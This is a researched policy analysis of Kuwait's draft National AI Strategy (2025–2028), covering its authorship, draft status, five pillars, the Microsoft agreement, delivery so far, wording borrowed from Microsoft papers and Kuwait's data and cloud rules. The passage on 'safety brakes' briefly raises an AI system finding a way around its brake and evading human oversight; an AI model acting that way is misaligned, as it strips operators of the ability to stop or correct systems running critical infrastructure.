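# Kuwait's draft National AI Strategy, 2025–2028

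## Who wrote the strategy and what status it has

The Kuwait National AI Strategy (2025–2028) is a draft government plan for bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into Kuwait's ministries, hospitals, schools, energy industry and private companies. It is part of New Kuwait Vision 2035, the state's long-term programme to depend less on oil and run the government more efficiently.

Several sources attribute the strategy to Kuwait's Central Agency for Information Technology (CAIT). *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025), which compares the AI strategies of the six Gulf Cooperation Council members, lists the Kuwaiti text as a 2024 CAIT publication and cites a PDF on CAIT's website. Abu Dhabi Week, reporting on a Boston Consulting Group study, also credits CAIT with developing the strategy, and AlMugtama's *Artificial Intelligence in Kuwait* (2025) gives CAIT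 as the source of its summary. These sources may all have drawn on the same file, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate confirmations would be. Other accounts of Kuwaiti AI policy often link the plan to the Communication and Information Technology Regulatory Authority (CITRA), the country's telecoms and IT regulator, but Muneera Al-Khalifa's *FALQs*, a December 2024 post on the US Law Library of Congress blog, mentions CITRA only as a body that contributes to Kuwait's digital transformation. An agency's name on the title page does not show which officials or advisers drafted the text.

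CAIT's PDF of the draft did not open on 6 December 2026, so this account of its contents relies on summaries, mainly Digital Watch's *The Kuwait National AI Strategy (2025-2028)*, and on the sentences that Albous and colleagues quote from the text. Summaries can present a proposal as something already done. AlMugtama reported in January 2025 that the government had launched a steering committee for AI, but in November 2025 the Kuwaiti law firm GLA & Company, in *Kuwait's AI Revolution*, still described the committee as a proposal in the draft.

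### CAIT, CITRA and the National Cybersecurity Center

CAIT is a government agency. The Government of Kazakhstan, whose diplomats discussed cooperation with Kuwait in 2026, describes it as responsible for the digital transformation of the public sector, for e-government and for carrying out the national digital strategy. GLA & Company add that it supports building a national cloud and using AI across public bodies.

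Kuwait set up CITRA under Law No. 37 of 2014 to regulate telecommunications and information technology. It licenses operators and enforces rules on privacy and cloud services. CITRA (2026) describes its mission as creating a competitive regulatory environment for communication and information technology. That description comes from a July 2026 brochure for Kuwait's campaign for a seat on the Council of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. The achievements listed in the brochure include closing all 3G networks and reusing their radio spectrum for 4G and 5G.

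The National Cybersecurity Center was established by Decision No. 37 of 2022. It oversees cybersecurity and the classification of data by sensitivity, and organisations need its approval before processing sensitive data outside Kuwait.

If a ministry wanted to run an AI service on a foreign company's cloud, three bodies would be involved, according to GLA & Company's description of the system. CAIT would oversee the project within the government, the cloud provider would need CITRA's authorisation to operate, and the National Cybersecurity Center would decide whether the ministry's sensitive records could leave the country. Under the draft, all three would sit on the proposed steering committee, which suggests that none of them now coordinates AI policy alone.

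Press coverage understandably blurs the distinction between CAIT and CITRA, because the two agencies appear together in public. Arab Times' *Kuwait partners with Microsoft to drive AI innovation and digital growth* (2025) reports that they signed a partnership with Microsoft together in March 2025, and that the minister at the ceremony, Omar Al-Omar, was responsible for telecommunications. Their leaders also speak at the same events. Arab Times' *Digital transformation conference is a national platform to support Kuwait Vision 2035* covers remarks by CAIT's acting head, Najat Ibrahim, on training, infrastructure and AI in government services, and by CITRA's vice-chair, Manal Al-Mazeed, on digital transformation as a national necessity. After an AI forum in October 2025, MENA Startup Digest's *Kuwait Outlines Ambitious AI Strategy Under New Kuwait 2035 Vision* presented the two agencies as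 jointly setting out a roadmap.

News reports differ on who runs CAIT. Arab Times' *Kuwait implements new strategies to drive innovation and digital transformation* (2025), which covers that forum, describes Khaled Al-Zamel, the chairman of CITRA, as also the acting director general of CAIT. MEA Tech Watch's *Kuwait Showcases AI and Digital Transformation Efforts at International Forum*, on the same event, gives the CAIT post to Ibrahim, as does The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait advances digital transformation to support national development goals*, on another 2025 conference. Ibrahim probably held the post, but anyone who read only the Arab Times report would reasonably conclude that one man ran both agencies and that either agency could have issued the strategy.

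A company that mistakes the plan for a CITRA document may read it as a regulator's announcement of future rules, backed by licences and fines. CAIT's task is to modernise the state, so its plan mainly covers what the government itself will do. A regulator or legislator would still need to impose any new duties on private firms.

### Microsoft's part

Microsoft had been publicly advising Kuwait before the draft appeared. In the company's *Kuwait's Digital Landscape* (2023), Antonio De Palmas, a Microsoft vice-president, wrote of a "strategic alliance" with the country and of speeding up its Vision 2035 through digital transformation. In 2024 Microsoft published *Kuwait National AI Strategy Framework*. The paper adapts the company's general framework for national AI strategies to Kuwait, as a guide for the government in shaping its own strategy. Microsoft describes the paper as its own work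 and presents the framework as consistent with Vision 2035.

Microsoft gave the government detailed advice on the subject in the year the draft dates from, but this doesn't establish that Microsoft wrote any of the draft. Showing that would require a statement from CAIT about how it prepared the text, or a comparison of the two documents that found shared passages. The March 2025 partnership doesn't settle the question either, because Microsoft and the two agencies signed it after the draft was already circulating.

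The company has a commercial interest because it sells cloud and AI services, and the partnership concerns the digital transformation of the government it advised. That interest is a reason to ask how much of the company's framework CAIT adopted, but it is not evidence of how much.

### Draft or adopted policy

Al-Khalifa's post of December 2024 is the earliest dated description of the document's status. She writes that Kuwait had "recently launched a draft" of the strategy and had not yet introduced rules specific to AI. "Launched" could be misread to mean that the strategy was final, because governments also launch finished policies. A month later AlMugtama, working from CAIT's material, listed the launch of the national strategy among the short-term steps still to come. The two accounts are consistent if CAIT had released a text that the government had not yet put into effect.

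Digital Watch, which tracks digital policy around the world, also labels its entry "Draft". The latest dated statement of the strategy's status comes from GLA & Company, a law firm in Kuwait that advises technology companies. In November 2025, eleven months into the period the plan covers, the firm called the strategy "forthcoming" and wrote of what it "is expected" to do. The firm has good reason to notice when a policy takes effect, so its wording is some evidence that the strategy was not yet in effect.

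Other authors write as though the strategy were already in place. Albous and colleagues state that every GCC member has launched or updated a national AI strategy, and they analyse Kuwait's text as one of six. Bendob's study for the Arab Monetary Fund, *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries* (2026), includes Kuwait's text in a set of eleven "official" strategies. In Abu Dhabi Week's report, Dmitry Garanin of the Boston Consulting Group says that Kuwait's challenge is now to move "from strategy to execution".

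None of this is evidence that the strategy was adopted. Albous and colleagues selected documents by date, subject and language, and their six include one for Bahrain, which they say elsewhere in the article lacks a comprehensive strategy. Bendob checked whether a national AI or digital strategy was publicly available, and he used the general digital strategies of Algeria and Lebanon where he had no separate AI strategy to analyse. A draft on a government website can meet both sets of criteria. Al-Khalifa records that Oman's Council of Ministers approved the national AI programme on 19 September 2024, but she gives no approval date for Kuwait.

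A search of English and Arabic news on 6 December 2026 found no Cabinet decision adopting the strategy and no final text. The search was short and could have missed a decision that appeared only in the official gazette or far down in a report on a Cabinet meeting. The closest match was from July 2026, when ministers approved a series of measures on AI in schools and government services and on digital skills for the young, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Kuwait Cabinet Backs AI-Powered Education and Digital Government Initiatives*. Arab Times' *Cabinet okays accounts, speeds digital drive* (2026) covers a session in the same month that touched on cloud computing, Google and Microsoft. The Cabinet does make decisions about AI, but approving separate initiatives does not amount to approving a national strategy.

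In October 2026 Al-Omar told the opening of a Gulf digitisation week that AI was no longer a technical luxury but a necessity for competitiveness, better services and more accurate decisions, according to Kuwait News' *وزير الاتصالات* (2026). In November Ibrahim, still acting head of CAIT, opened a conference on digital transformation. العبدان (2026) reported on it under the headline *تكنولوجيا المعلومات الذكاء الاصطناعي محور رئيسي في مسيرة التحول الرقمي بالكويت*, which calls AI a main axis of Kuwait's digital transformation. After the July decisions and before these two speeches, CAIT and the United Nations Development Programme assessed the country's AI capabilities and gaps, which UNDP's *Kuwait Assesses AI Opportunities and Priorities* (2026) says will help set future priorities. A government might commission such a study before finishing a strategy or while carrying one out, so the assessment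 does not show whether the strategy was finished.

The strategy appears to still be a draft, with nearly two of its four years gone. Ministries may be acting on it anyway, since they can start projects without a Cabinet vote, but there is no published decision to hold officials to. Albous and colleagues found from the text itself that Kuwait had identified its problems and set out policies in response, but lacked the political drive to turn the strategy into action. They called for actionable steps, accountability and measurable outcomes. Their evidence stops in January 2025, but nothing in the news of 2026 clearly contradicts their finding.

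### New Kuwait Vision 2035

The draft takes its purpose from New Kuwait Vision 2035, a programme about a decade older. Records differ on when the programme began. The UN Economic and Social Commission for Western Asia (ESCWA) has two entries for the programme's development plan, almost identical in wording. *Kuwait Vision 35 “New Kuwait”* (2015) is dated May 2015, and *New Kuwait 2035* (2016) is dated January 2016. Both describe a plan to make Kuwait a financial and trade hub that attracts investors, with private companies leading the economy and state institutions supporting them.

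An opinion article, IndraStra's *The “New Kuwait”* (2017), lists the plan's seven pillars, which had 164 programmes under them. The pillars are public administration, a more diverse economy, infrastructure, living standards, health care, the labour market and Kuwait's position in the world. The same article puts oil at around 90 per cent of government revenue at the time, which explains the pillar on diversifying the economy. The pillars on public administration and the labour market have a related cause. The United Nations country programme for Kuwait describes policies that come close to guaranteeing citizens a public-sector job, along with generous subsidies and cash transfers. These benefits took more than half of the state budget in 2016–2017. With over 70 per cent of citizens under 34, the cost would keep growing unless the private sector employed more of them.

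The government carries out the vision through multi-year development plans. The third, the Supreme Council for Planning and Development's *Kuwait National Development Plan 2020-25*, announces a shift from government spending to private business as the source of growth and ties its goals to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. ESCWA's *Kuwait National Development Plan 2020-2025* (2019) also includes the aim of creating more private-sector jobs for Kuwaitis.

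The next development plan covers 2025–2028, the same years as the draft AI strategy, and already includes AI projects. The International Trade Administration's *Kuwait ICT Smart Library Systems Project*, a US government notice for exporters, describes a $15 million project to equip public libraries with AI, digital collections and robots by the end of 2028. The matching dates suggest that CAIT timed its strategy to the planning cycle. They also mean that an AI project can be included in the development plan and funded through it even if the Cabinet never adopts the strategy.

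In Digital Watch's summary, the draft's promised contribution to Vision 2035 is a more diverse economy, more efficient public services and a workforce trained for industries that use AI. Together these are supposed to create a knowledge-based economy, which relies more on skills and technology than on raw materials, and to make Kuwait a leader in AI innovation by 2028. The draft's five pillars, or groups of measures, follow from those aims. The draft overlaps most with Vision 2035 in public administration, diversification and the labour market; Albous and colleagues, for example, quote its call to "invest in human capital development and promote lifelong learning". It is harder to tell how large the contribution should be, because Digital Watch reports no targets for non-oil income, private-sector jobs or government savings, only an intention to set indicators later.

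## The five pillars, the timetable and what has been delivered

Digital Watch lists five pillars in the draft strategy: an AI hub, change in named sectors, governance, the workforce, and an AI "ecosystem", meaning the start-ups, investors and universities that a local industry needs. AlMugtama's summary has clear counterparts for governance, the workforce and the ecosystem, but it has no headings for the hub or the sectors, and it adds separate ones for data and digital infrastructure and for coordination between agencies. The five pillars may therefore be Digital Watch's way of organising the text, and CAIT's own chapter headings could be different.

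### What the pillars propose

The first pillar would make Kuwait a centre for AI research and business through research facilities, partnerships between the government and private companies, and exchanges of knowledge with other countries. This fits Vision 2035's aims of a more diverse economy and a stronger position in the world. Digital Watch links the draft only to the vision as a whole, so matching each pillar to a specific aim takes some inference. The summary gives no location, field of work or operator for the research facilities.

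The second pillar is the most concrete. It names uses of AI in six areas:

- Government: AI services that make administration more efficient.
- Healthcare: predictive analytics, which estimates from past records how likely a patient is to fall ill or need treatment, and telemedicine, which lets doctors see patients remotely.
- Energy: forecasts of demand, and adjustments to make the system run more efficiently.
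- Education: adaptive learning systems, which change the exercises according to how each pupil is doing, and career advice from AI.
- Transport and urban infrastructure: traffic management and "smart mobility", a loose term for transport services that run on live data.
- Public safety and justice: crime prediction, emergency response and legal assistance.

Most of these uses serve Vision 2035's aims for public administration, health care or infrastructure. The risks vary widely. Engineers find out within hours if a forecast of electricity demand is wrong, but an error in crime prediction could bring police attention to an innocent person and might never be discovered. Digital Watch does not specify whether the draft's crime prediction would cover places, individuals or both.

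The third pillar, on governance, privacy and security, proposes safety rules and a legal framework for AI. It relates most closely to the aim of a better-run state.

Under the fourth pillar, the government would offer training programmes and scholarships, set up innovation hubs for local talent and run campaigns to teach the public digital skills. AlMugtama also lists updated academic curricula and courses for young people and professionals. This pillar matches Vision 2035's aim of having more Kuwaitis work in private companies. Training helps with that only if companies want to hire people with the new skills, so its effect depends on the growth of a local AI industry.

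The fifth pillar is supposed to create that industry. It includes incubators, which give start-ups premises, advice and sometimes money, and support through venture capital (investment in young companies in return for a share of them). It also includes conferences, workshops, hackathons (short programming contests) and joint work between companies and universities. AlMugtama mentions attracting foreign as well as local investors. Like the hub, this pillar serves economic diversification.

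The pillars overlap. Links with industry appear under both the hub and the ecosystem, and the innovation hubs listed under the workforce could belong to either. The overlap matters more because neither summary names a ministry or agency responsible for any measure. AlMugtama mentions only a steering committee to coordinate the work. Judging by their roles, the Ministry of Health would presumably run telemedicine and CAIT would presumably lead on government services.

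### Timetable and indicators

Digital Watch describes three stages. In year 1 the government would establish an AI Center of Excellence, launch pilot projects in key sectors and build a central, shared store of data that AI systems could draw on. In years 2 and 3 it would expand AI in government services, strengthen cybersecurity and digital infrastructure, train workers and promote investment. In the final stage, "2028 and beyond", it would fully integrate AI into the public and private sectors and make Kuwait a regional leader.

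Going by the years in the strategy's title, year 1 is 2025 and year 2 ends in December 2026. CAIT could instead count from the day the Cabinet adopts the strategy, in which case year 1 may not have started. That would be hard to reconcile with a final stage in 2028.

AlMugtama's timetable is less detailed. Its short-term steps are launching the strategy and starting pilot projects, and it mentions central data storage elsewhere without a deadline. Pilot projects are the only first-year item in both summaries.

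Neither summary contains a budget or a numerical target. The full text may have figures that both left out, but the call by Albous and colleagues for measurable outcomes suggests it has few. "Full integration" is especially hard to check without a definition. A ministry that has given its staff a writing assistant and one that has rebuilt its services around AI could both claim to have achieved it.

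Under the draft, the government would use key performance indicators to judge its own progress. According to Digital Watch, these would track the implementation of AI across sectors. AlMugtama also describes regular data collection to assess whether the strategy's measures work, with progress reports and an independent evaluation. Counting the ministries that use AI would measure implementation, but not effects such as shorter waits for permits. Neither summary names an indicator. CAIT would also need baseline figures to show an improvement by 2028.

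### The Microsoft agreement

The largest publicly announced AI project of the plan's first year was the agreement that CAIT and CITRA signed with Microsoft in March 2025. Microsoft (2025) described it in a press statement, and the minister, Omar Al-Omar, outlined much the same package to reporters, according to Arab Times. Most of the package had still not been delivered at the end of 2026.

| Promised in March 2025 | Evidence by early December 2026 |
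|---|---|
| An Azure Region, a group of data centres for Microsoft's cloud service | Still a plan in September 2026 |
| A Technology Innovation Hub with an AI Innovation Center | Microsoft opened an innovation centre in November 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, for government employees | Government decision to deploy it; no published number of users |
| Centres of excellence for Copilot and for cloud services | No reported opening |
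| Cybersphere, a cybersecurity platform for the government | No reported launch |
| Training in AI and cybersecurity | Programme launched; no published number of trainees |

The Azure Region matters most to the draft's later stages. With data centres inside Kuwait, ministries could use large AI systems without seeking approval to process sensitive data abroad. Microsoft's statement announces an "intent" to establish the region and gives no opening date, site or sum of money. It also quotes Judson Althoff, then the company's chief commercial officer, on "the launch of our new AI powered Azure Region", which on its own could suggest that the data centres already existed.

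They did not, and there has been little sign of progress since. An undated list of Middle East announcements on Microsoft's data-centre website includes Kuwait's region only as an intention, while it shows an open region in Qatar and finished construction at three sites in Saudi Arabia. *К 2030 году Microsoft инвестирует в страны Персидского залива $10 млрд* (Авдеев, 2026), a Russian trade report based on Datacenter Dynamics, still described the Kuwaiti region in September 2026 as a plan announced in 2025.

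Microsoft did renew its commitment to the Gulf that month. TradeArabia's *Microsoft commits over $10bn to Middle East AI, cloud expansion* (2026) reports that the company will spend more than $10 billion through 2030 in Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The sum covers construction and running costs, and the coverage gives no separate figure for Kuwait. Kuwait's share may be small. Авдеев notes that Microsoft had already committed $7.9 billion to the Emirates for 2026–2029. If the new total includes that money, a little over $2 billion would be left for the other three countries. Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026) quotes an executive saying the company is "sustaining" its planned investments, so some double counting is plausible.

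The Iran war is a possible reason for delay, but none of the reports cited here attributes the lack of progress in Kuwait to it, and the cloud region there had no public opening date to miss. Semafor's *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf* (2026) calls the spending a vote of confidence in a region whose technology plans the war had put in doubt. Авдеев reports that Iranian attacks damaged an Amazon data centre in Bahrain so badly that Amazon could not restore access to it. Microsoft plans new undersea and overland cables as backup connections in response to this danger.

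The innovation centre is the clearest result of the agreement. The prime minister attended its opening on 15 November 2026, as Arab Times' *Kuwait PM attends opening of Microsoft’s digital innovation center* (2026) also reports. Kuwait News describes it as a place where government agencies, start-ups, developers and students can explore AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity. It is probably the hub that Microsoft promised twenty months earlier under a slightly different name.

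It is uncertain whether Microsoft's centre is also the AI Center of Excellence in the draft. The Kuwait News report connects it with Vision 2035 and does not mention the national AI strategy. A national centre might also be expected to compare suppliers and advise ministries on which to choose, but this one belongs to a supplier. Al Bawaba's *Kuwait's Status as an “AI Practitioner” Presents Opportunities*, a press release on the Boston Consulting Group study, lists the AI Center of Excellence among the initiatives that must still lead to "tangible outcomes". It does not make clear whether the centre existed at the time. If Microsoft's centre is meant to fill the role, it opened more than ten months after year 1 ended.

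### Pilot projects

The best evidence of a working system is Tarasul Plus, which the Ministry of Finance launched in June 2025 to handle official correspondence and describes as AI-powered. According to MEA Tech Watch's *Kuwait Finance Ministry Reaffirms Commitment to Expanding Digital Transformation* (2025), the ministry's undersecretary, Aseel Al-Munifi, announced on the sidelines of a Microsoft AI summit that October that the system had won an award for AI excellence. Tarasul Plus fits the draft's plans for government services and arrived within year 1. But the ministry may well have started work on it before the draft appeared, and figures on time saved would be better evidence of its value than an award.

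Karim, the general manager of Microsoft Kuwait, made a much larger claim in *AI at the Heart of Vision 2035*, his review of 2025. He wrote that the country was no longer just testing AI but "deploying it at national scale". He had a commercial reason to say so, and he gave no figures for systems, agencies or users. His main examples are the planned cloud region, a Microsoft event and the government's decision to give its employees Copilot, whose effects he described in the future tense.

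Remarks at the opening of the innovation centre also seem inconsistent with Karim's claim. According to Kuwait News, Naim Yazbeck, Microsoft's president for the Middle East and Africa, said the company wanted to help organisations move beyond trials and achieve real effects on a large scale. There would have been less need for such help if AI had already been in use across the country a year earlier.

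The government's own statements were more modest. In February 2026 Al-Omar told a reporter that Kuwait was "setting the foundation for better things to come" and that new AI projects would "be revealed at the right time". Ghanem's *‘No longer a future concept’: Gulf states accelerate push for AI innovation* compares his remarks with those of an Omani official, who said that Oman had completed pilots in health, education, justice and procurement. Al-Omar listed no pilots, though he may have had some that he did not want to discuss.

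By October 2026, officials were still talking mostly about what AI could do. Arab Times' *Kuwait aims to modernize govt operations through AI* (2026) presents the argument that AI is a necessity, which Al-Omar also made that month. This is a reason to use AI in government, but it isn't evidence that a ministry is using it.

There is less public evidence of progress in the other sectors. The Cabinet approved measures on AI in schools in July 2026, in year 2, and the AI library project is due by the end of 2028. Hospitals, power companies or the police may be running trials that are unpublicised or unconnected to the strategy. An evaluator would need a list of pilots from CAIT to tell these cases apart.

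### Google Cloud and the data repository

Kuwait also has a framework agreement with Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and storage. In April 2025 CAIT told government bodies that work on the cloud transformation project under this agreement was complete, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait strengthens cybersecurity with new digital crisis response center* (2025). The article does not specify what the work involved or how many agencies had moved their systems. Finishing a cloud project also does not by itself create a central data repository, because agencies can rent space from the same provider and still keep their records separate and in incompatible formats.

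In April 2025, CAIT was also still urging agencies to classify their electronic data under the National Cybersecurity Center's policy. Classification has to come early because officials need to know how sensitive a record is before they can decide where to store it and who may use it. The need for this urging suggests that a shared repository by the end of the year was an ambitious goal.

Work on data continued through 2026, mostly on the steps that come before a repository. Kuwait News reported that in July the Ministry of Defence signed a protocol with CAIT on digital transformation and developing data exchange between government bodies. An exchange lets one agency request a record from another, while a repository gathers the records in one place. An exchange may be better for sensitive data, since a single breach of a repository would expose everything. But an exchange is harder to use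 for training AI systems, because developers often need large amounts of data together.

Much of the government's information is still on paper. In June 2026 CAIT sent the State Audit Bureau, the public auditor, a project contract worth KD 9,992,000, or a little over $30 million, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait eyes end to paper transactions within 3 years* (2026). At the end of November Al-Omar spoke at the launch of a "paperless government" project, which CAIT is carrying out with Google Cloud, the records company Iron Mountain and a third firm, according to Al-Wasat's *«حكومة بلا ورق».. خطوة نحو بناء منظومة رقمية متكاملة* (2026).

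Counting three years from June 2026, this project would run until mid-2029. If ministries are still moving off paper then, they can't have met the draft's goal of fully integrating AI by 2028 in any strong sense, because AI systems can only work with digitised records.

### Training

Training has produced more visible activity than most other measures, although much of it comes from Microsoft. Ghanem reports that Kuwait launched a programme with the company in 2025 to teach citizens AI and cloud skills. At the November 2026 opening, the prime minister heard a presentation on Kuwait Skills, a joint initiative of Microsoft and CAIT. According to Al-Jarida's *«مايكروسوفت» تفتتح مركزاً للابتكار والتحول الرقمي في الكويت* (2026), the initiative is meant to improve job opportunities and prepare Kuwaiti government employees to innovate and use AI. It is unclear whether Kuwait Skills is the 2025 programme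 or a new one.

Two days after the opening, the newspaper Al-Anba reported that the Kuwait Chamber of Commerce and Industry and the National Leaders Institute had organised a workshop for government leaders on AI basics and governance (*الغرفة نظمت ورشة للقيادات الحكومية حول توظيف الذكاء الاصطناعي وحوكمته*, 2026). Senior officials will need to understand AI governance if they are to approve AI projects.

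None of this coverage reports how many people finished a course or what they could do afterwards. Kuwait Skills and the workshop were both aimed at state employees. That makes sense if the goal is better public services, but it does less for Vision 2035's aim of moving Kuwaitis into private companies, which would depend more on the scholarships, incubators and venture capital in the draft. Microsoft's announcements mention support for start-ups, and its new centre is open to them, but they don't describe a fund or an incubator.

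### The UNDP assessment

The assessment that UNDP and CAIT announced in September 2026 uses the AI Landscape Assessment, a UNDP tool for judging how ready a country is to adopt and govern AI. In Kuwait it covers the wider AI ecosystem, the use of AI in government, and regulation and ethics. UNDP reports that the two organisations brought together representatives of government, private companies, universities, civil society and development partners to share their experience.

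Abdulkarim Alfouzan, who supervises research and studies at CAIT, said that the assessment "points to the gaps we need to close as we move forward". The draft's timetable called for AI to start expanding across government services in 2026, but CAIT was still gathering information to help it decide which services to start with. Officials may already have known about some of the gaps, and a check halfway through a four-year plan can be good practice. But UNDP expects the results to provide "a stronger evidence base for the next steps", which implies that the existing evidence needed improvement.

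The assessment could also supply the missing baseline for the performance indicators, at least from 2026 onwards. It would not replace the independent evaluation that AlMugtama describes, because CAIT is a partner in the assessment, which measures readiness rather than whether the government has kept its promises. UNDP's announcement contains no findings or date for publishing them, so it does not show which gaps Alfouzan had in mind.

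## Governance, ethics and the law already in force

The draft makes several proposals on regulation and ethics, but they won't bind anyone until the government turns them into rules. For now, Kuwait has to control AI mainly through its existing rules on personal data, cloud services and cybersecurity.

### The steering committee

According to GLA & Company, the draft's High-Level Steering Committee would include senior people from CAIT, CITRA, the National Cybersecurity Center, the main ministries, universities and private companies. It would coordinate national AI projects and align regulation, infrastructure and innovation. The firm mentions no power to issue rules, stop a project or spend money. Without such powers, the committee could only advise a ministry to change an AI system.

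The draft's full text may give the committee more authority. Microsoft's *Empowering governments to lead in the AI era* (2024), a general guide to writing national AI strategies, also describes a "high-level steering committee", which makes decisions as well as coordinating. Task forces under it look for uses of AI in each sector, and government departments handle policy and regulation.

Companies have seats on the committee in both versions. They know what AI systems can do, but some would sell those systems to ministries on the same committee. GLA & Company mentions no conflict-of-interest rules, and its list of members includes no civil society groups.

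AlMugtama was probably wrong to report in January 2025 that the government had already launched the committee. The article names no chair, founding decision or meeting, and GLA & Company were still calling the committee a proposal ten months later. A similar mix of officials, companies and academics took part in the 2026 assessment of Kuwait's AI readiness, but UNDP's announcement does not mention a committee. AlMugtama more likely mistook a proposal for a decision, though the government could have formed the committee quietly.

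### Safety brakes and shared responsibility

GLA & Company reports that the draft proposes AI safety frameworks, including "safety brakes" for critical infrastructure. A safety brake lets people slow or stop an AI system that controls something like a power grid. The firm does not explain how the brakes would work in Kuwait, but Microsoft's policy paper *Governing AI* (2023) sets out a detailed version of the idea.

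Microsoft's proposal has four steps:

1. The government defines which AI systems need a brake. Microsoft suggests starting with systems that affect large networks, control physical equipment, act with some independence and could cause harm on a large scale.
2. Developers build the brake into the system. The system must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or switch off if it starts to misbehave.
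3. Operators test the system in the setting where they plan to use it, and then monitor it.
4. The system runs only in licensed data centres, whose operators have a separate way to intervene if the first brake fails.

Under these criteria, a writing assistant in the electricity ministry would not need a brake, but a system that could cut power to a district probably would. Kuwait would have to decide who does each job. CITRA already authorises cloud providers, so it could plausibly license the data centres. Judging whether a brake works at a power or desalination plant would take engineers who know the plant.

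A capable enough AI system could find a way around its brake. Microsoft responded to this concern in 2023 by saying that outside testers had found GPT-4 and Claude, two leading models of the time, unable to evade human oversight. Much more capable models have since replaced them, so Kuwait would need to test the systems it installs rather than rely on those results. Microsoft's second brake is a better answer, because it would still be there if the first failed. Operators could also keep manual controls, and staff who know how to use them.

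The draft also proposes a model of shared responsibility. According to GLA & Company, it defines what regulators and technology providers must each do to protect AI systems and data. Microsoft's 2023 paper instead divides responsibility among the organisations that run applications, models and data centres. The paper would apply existing law to most applications and add new licences for the most powerful models.

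GLA & Company's description leaves out the ministry or hospital that uses the system. If the draft leaves it out too, that is a serious gap, because that institution decides whether a doctor or police officer checks the AI's output before acting on it.

### Wording shared with Microsoft

The two Microsoft texts share more with the draft than the idea of safety brakes. In several places the wording is almost the same.

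| Subject | Microsoft | The Kuwaiti draft |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | "safety brakes for AI systems that control critical infrastructure" (2023) | "safety brakes for critical infrastructure", as summarised by GLA & Company |
| Law | "a broader legal and regulatory framework" (2023) | "a broader legal and regulatory framework", as summarised by Al-Khalifa |
| Security | "safeguard sensitive data and mitigate cybersecurity risks" (2024) | "safeguard sensitive data and mitigate cybersecurity risks", as summarised by Al-Khalifa |
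| Data | "policies and standards focused on security, privacy, quality, and access" (2024) | "policies and standards to govern data security, privacy, quality, and access", as quoted by Albous and colleagues |
| Public services | "implementing automation in administrative processes, introducing chatbots for support services" (2024) | "Implementing AI-powered automation in administrative processes, introducing AI chatbots for citizen support", as quoted by Albous and colleagues |

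The last two rows are the best evidence, because Albous and colleagues quote the draft directly. The passage on data also continues the same way in both texts, covering secure data sharing between government, researchers and businesses, then central storage, data quality and security. The Kuwaiti version reads like a simplified edit of Microsoft's.

The structure also matches Microsoft's 2024 guide. One chapter of the guide offers eight sample objectives, five of which correspond to the five pillars in Digital Watch's summary. A later chapter gives six steps for carrying out a strategy, and AlMugtama's headings follow them in the same order, with an extra one on start-ups and investment. Each summary may have followed a different chapter, which could explain why they divide the draft so differently.

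The overlap is so extensive that CAIT's draft almost certainly drew on Microsoft's material, probably through the paper the company adapted for Kuwait. Microsoft says it worked on that paper in "close collaboration with the Kuwaiti Government". Microsoft is unlikely to have borrowed from CAIT, since the 2023 paper came out well before the draft and Microsoft describes its Kuwait paper as an adaptation of its global framework. The matching words don't show who put them into the draft. CAIT's staff could have edited Microsoft's text, or Microsoft could have supplied a version.

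Governments can properly use a guide that a company published for them, but some of Microsoft's proposals would affect the market for its own cloud services. Licensing data centres, for instance, would put new duties on Microsoft, but it could also keep out smaller competitors that can't afford to comply. Microsoft's 2023 paper says that infrastructure operators could qualify for a licence without being large cloud companies. CAIT would still be wise to get advice on such rules from someone who doesn't sell cloud services.

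### Ethical principles

Albous and colleagues found four ethical principles in the Kuwaiti text: privacy and data protection, accountability, transparency, and robustness and safety. Fairness and human oversight were not among them. The paper also quotes a promise that the government will set an example by adopting and governing AI responsibly.

Four of the six values in Microsoft's 2024 guide are close to the principles that Albous and colleagues found. The other two are fairness and inclusiveness. CAIT may have dropped them, Microsoft may have left them out of its Kuwait paper, or the researchers may have missed them. If fairness is missing from the draft, the omission matters because an AI system can keep data private, explain its results and run reliably while still treating one group of people worse than another.

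The sources conflict on human oversight. AlMugtama, crediting CAIT, reports that the strategy includes more human oversight of AI systems, along with security and resilience measures to protect critical infrastructure. This resembles the passage on safety brakes in Microsoft's guide, which calls for "effective human oversight, resilience, and robustness". The draft therefore probably does mention oversight, at least in connection with infrastructure.

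Albous and colleagues may not have counted a mention of oversight that was limited to infrastructure such as power plants. But they say their method covered every discussion of a term, wherever it appeared, so they may have missed it. Their coders agreed well but not perfectly, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. If the draft mentions oversight only for infrastructure, it would let people stop an AI system that runs a power plant without requiring anyone to check an AI system's decision about a citizen.

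### The rules in force

CITRA's main tool is the Data Privacy Protection Regulation. According to GLA & Company, CITRA's authority covers any business that offers communications or IT services in Kuwait, including cloud platforms, app developers and AI services that process users' data.

Under the regulation, a provider needs a lawful basis for processing personal data, such as consent, a legal obligation or necessity. It must publish a notice in Arabic and English explaining why it collects the data, how long it keeps them and how it transfers them. Anyone under 18 needs a guardian's consent. Users can ask to see, correct or erase their data and can object to the provider using them.

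GLA & Company does not list a right to an explanation of an automated decision or to human review of it. Either right would help someone who received a wrong decision from an AI system. The right to correct data helps only when the data is wrong, and a system can produce a wrong decision from accurate data.

The rules on security breaches are stricter. Providers often have to report a major incident within 24 hours and other reportable breaches within 72 hours. CITRA can fine a provider up to KD 1 million (a little over $3 million) per violation, although other legal limits may lower the maximum. It can also suspend a provider's authorisation or cancel it, which would probably be worse than the fine for a large cloud company. CITRA can refer cases of unauthorised disclosure or interception for prosecution, and a provider may have to compensate affected users.

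The Cloud Computing Regulatory Framework also requires cloud providers to get CITRA's authorisation before they start operating and to meet standards for security and continuity of service. When a contract ends, they must securely return or destroy the customer's data, which makes it easier for a ministry to change suppliers. This may help less if the supplier has already trained an AI model on the ministry's records, because returning the records does not remove what the model has learned from them.

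The National Cybersecurity Center's rules depend on the kind of data. An organisation that handles electronic information must have a process for classifying it by sensitivity, and the center reviews and approves that process. The organisation also needs the center's permission before it stores or processes sensitive information abroad. GLA & Company describe three ways of handling such data:

- Keep all the sensitive data in Kuwait.
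- Divide the work between systems and replace the details that identify people with codes.
- Use a cloud service for which the customer holds the encryption keys.

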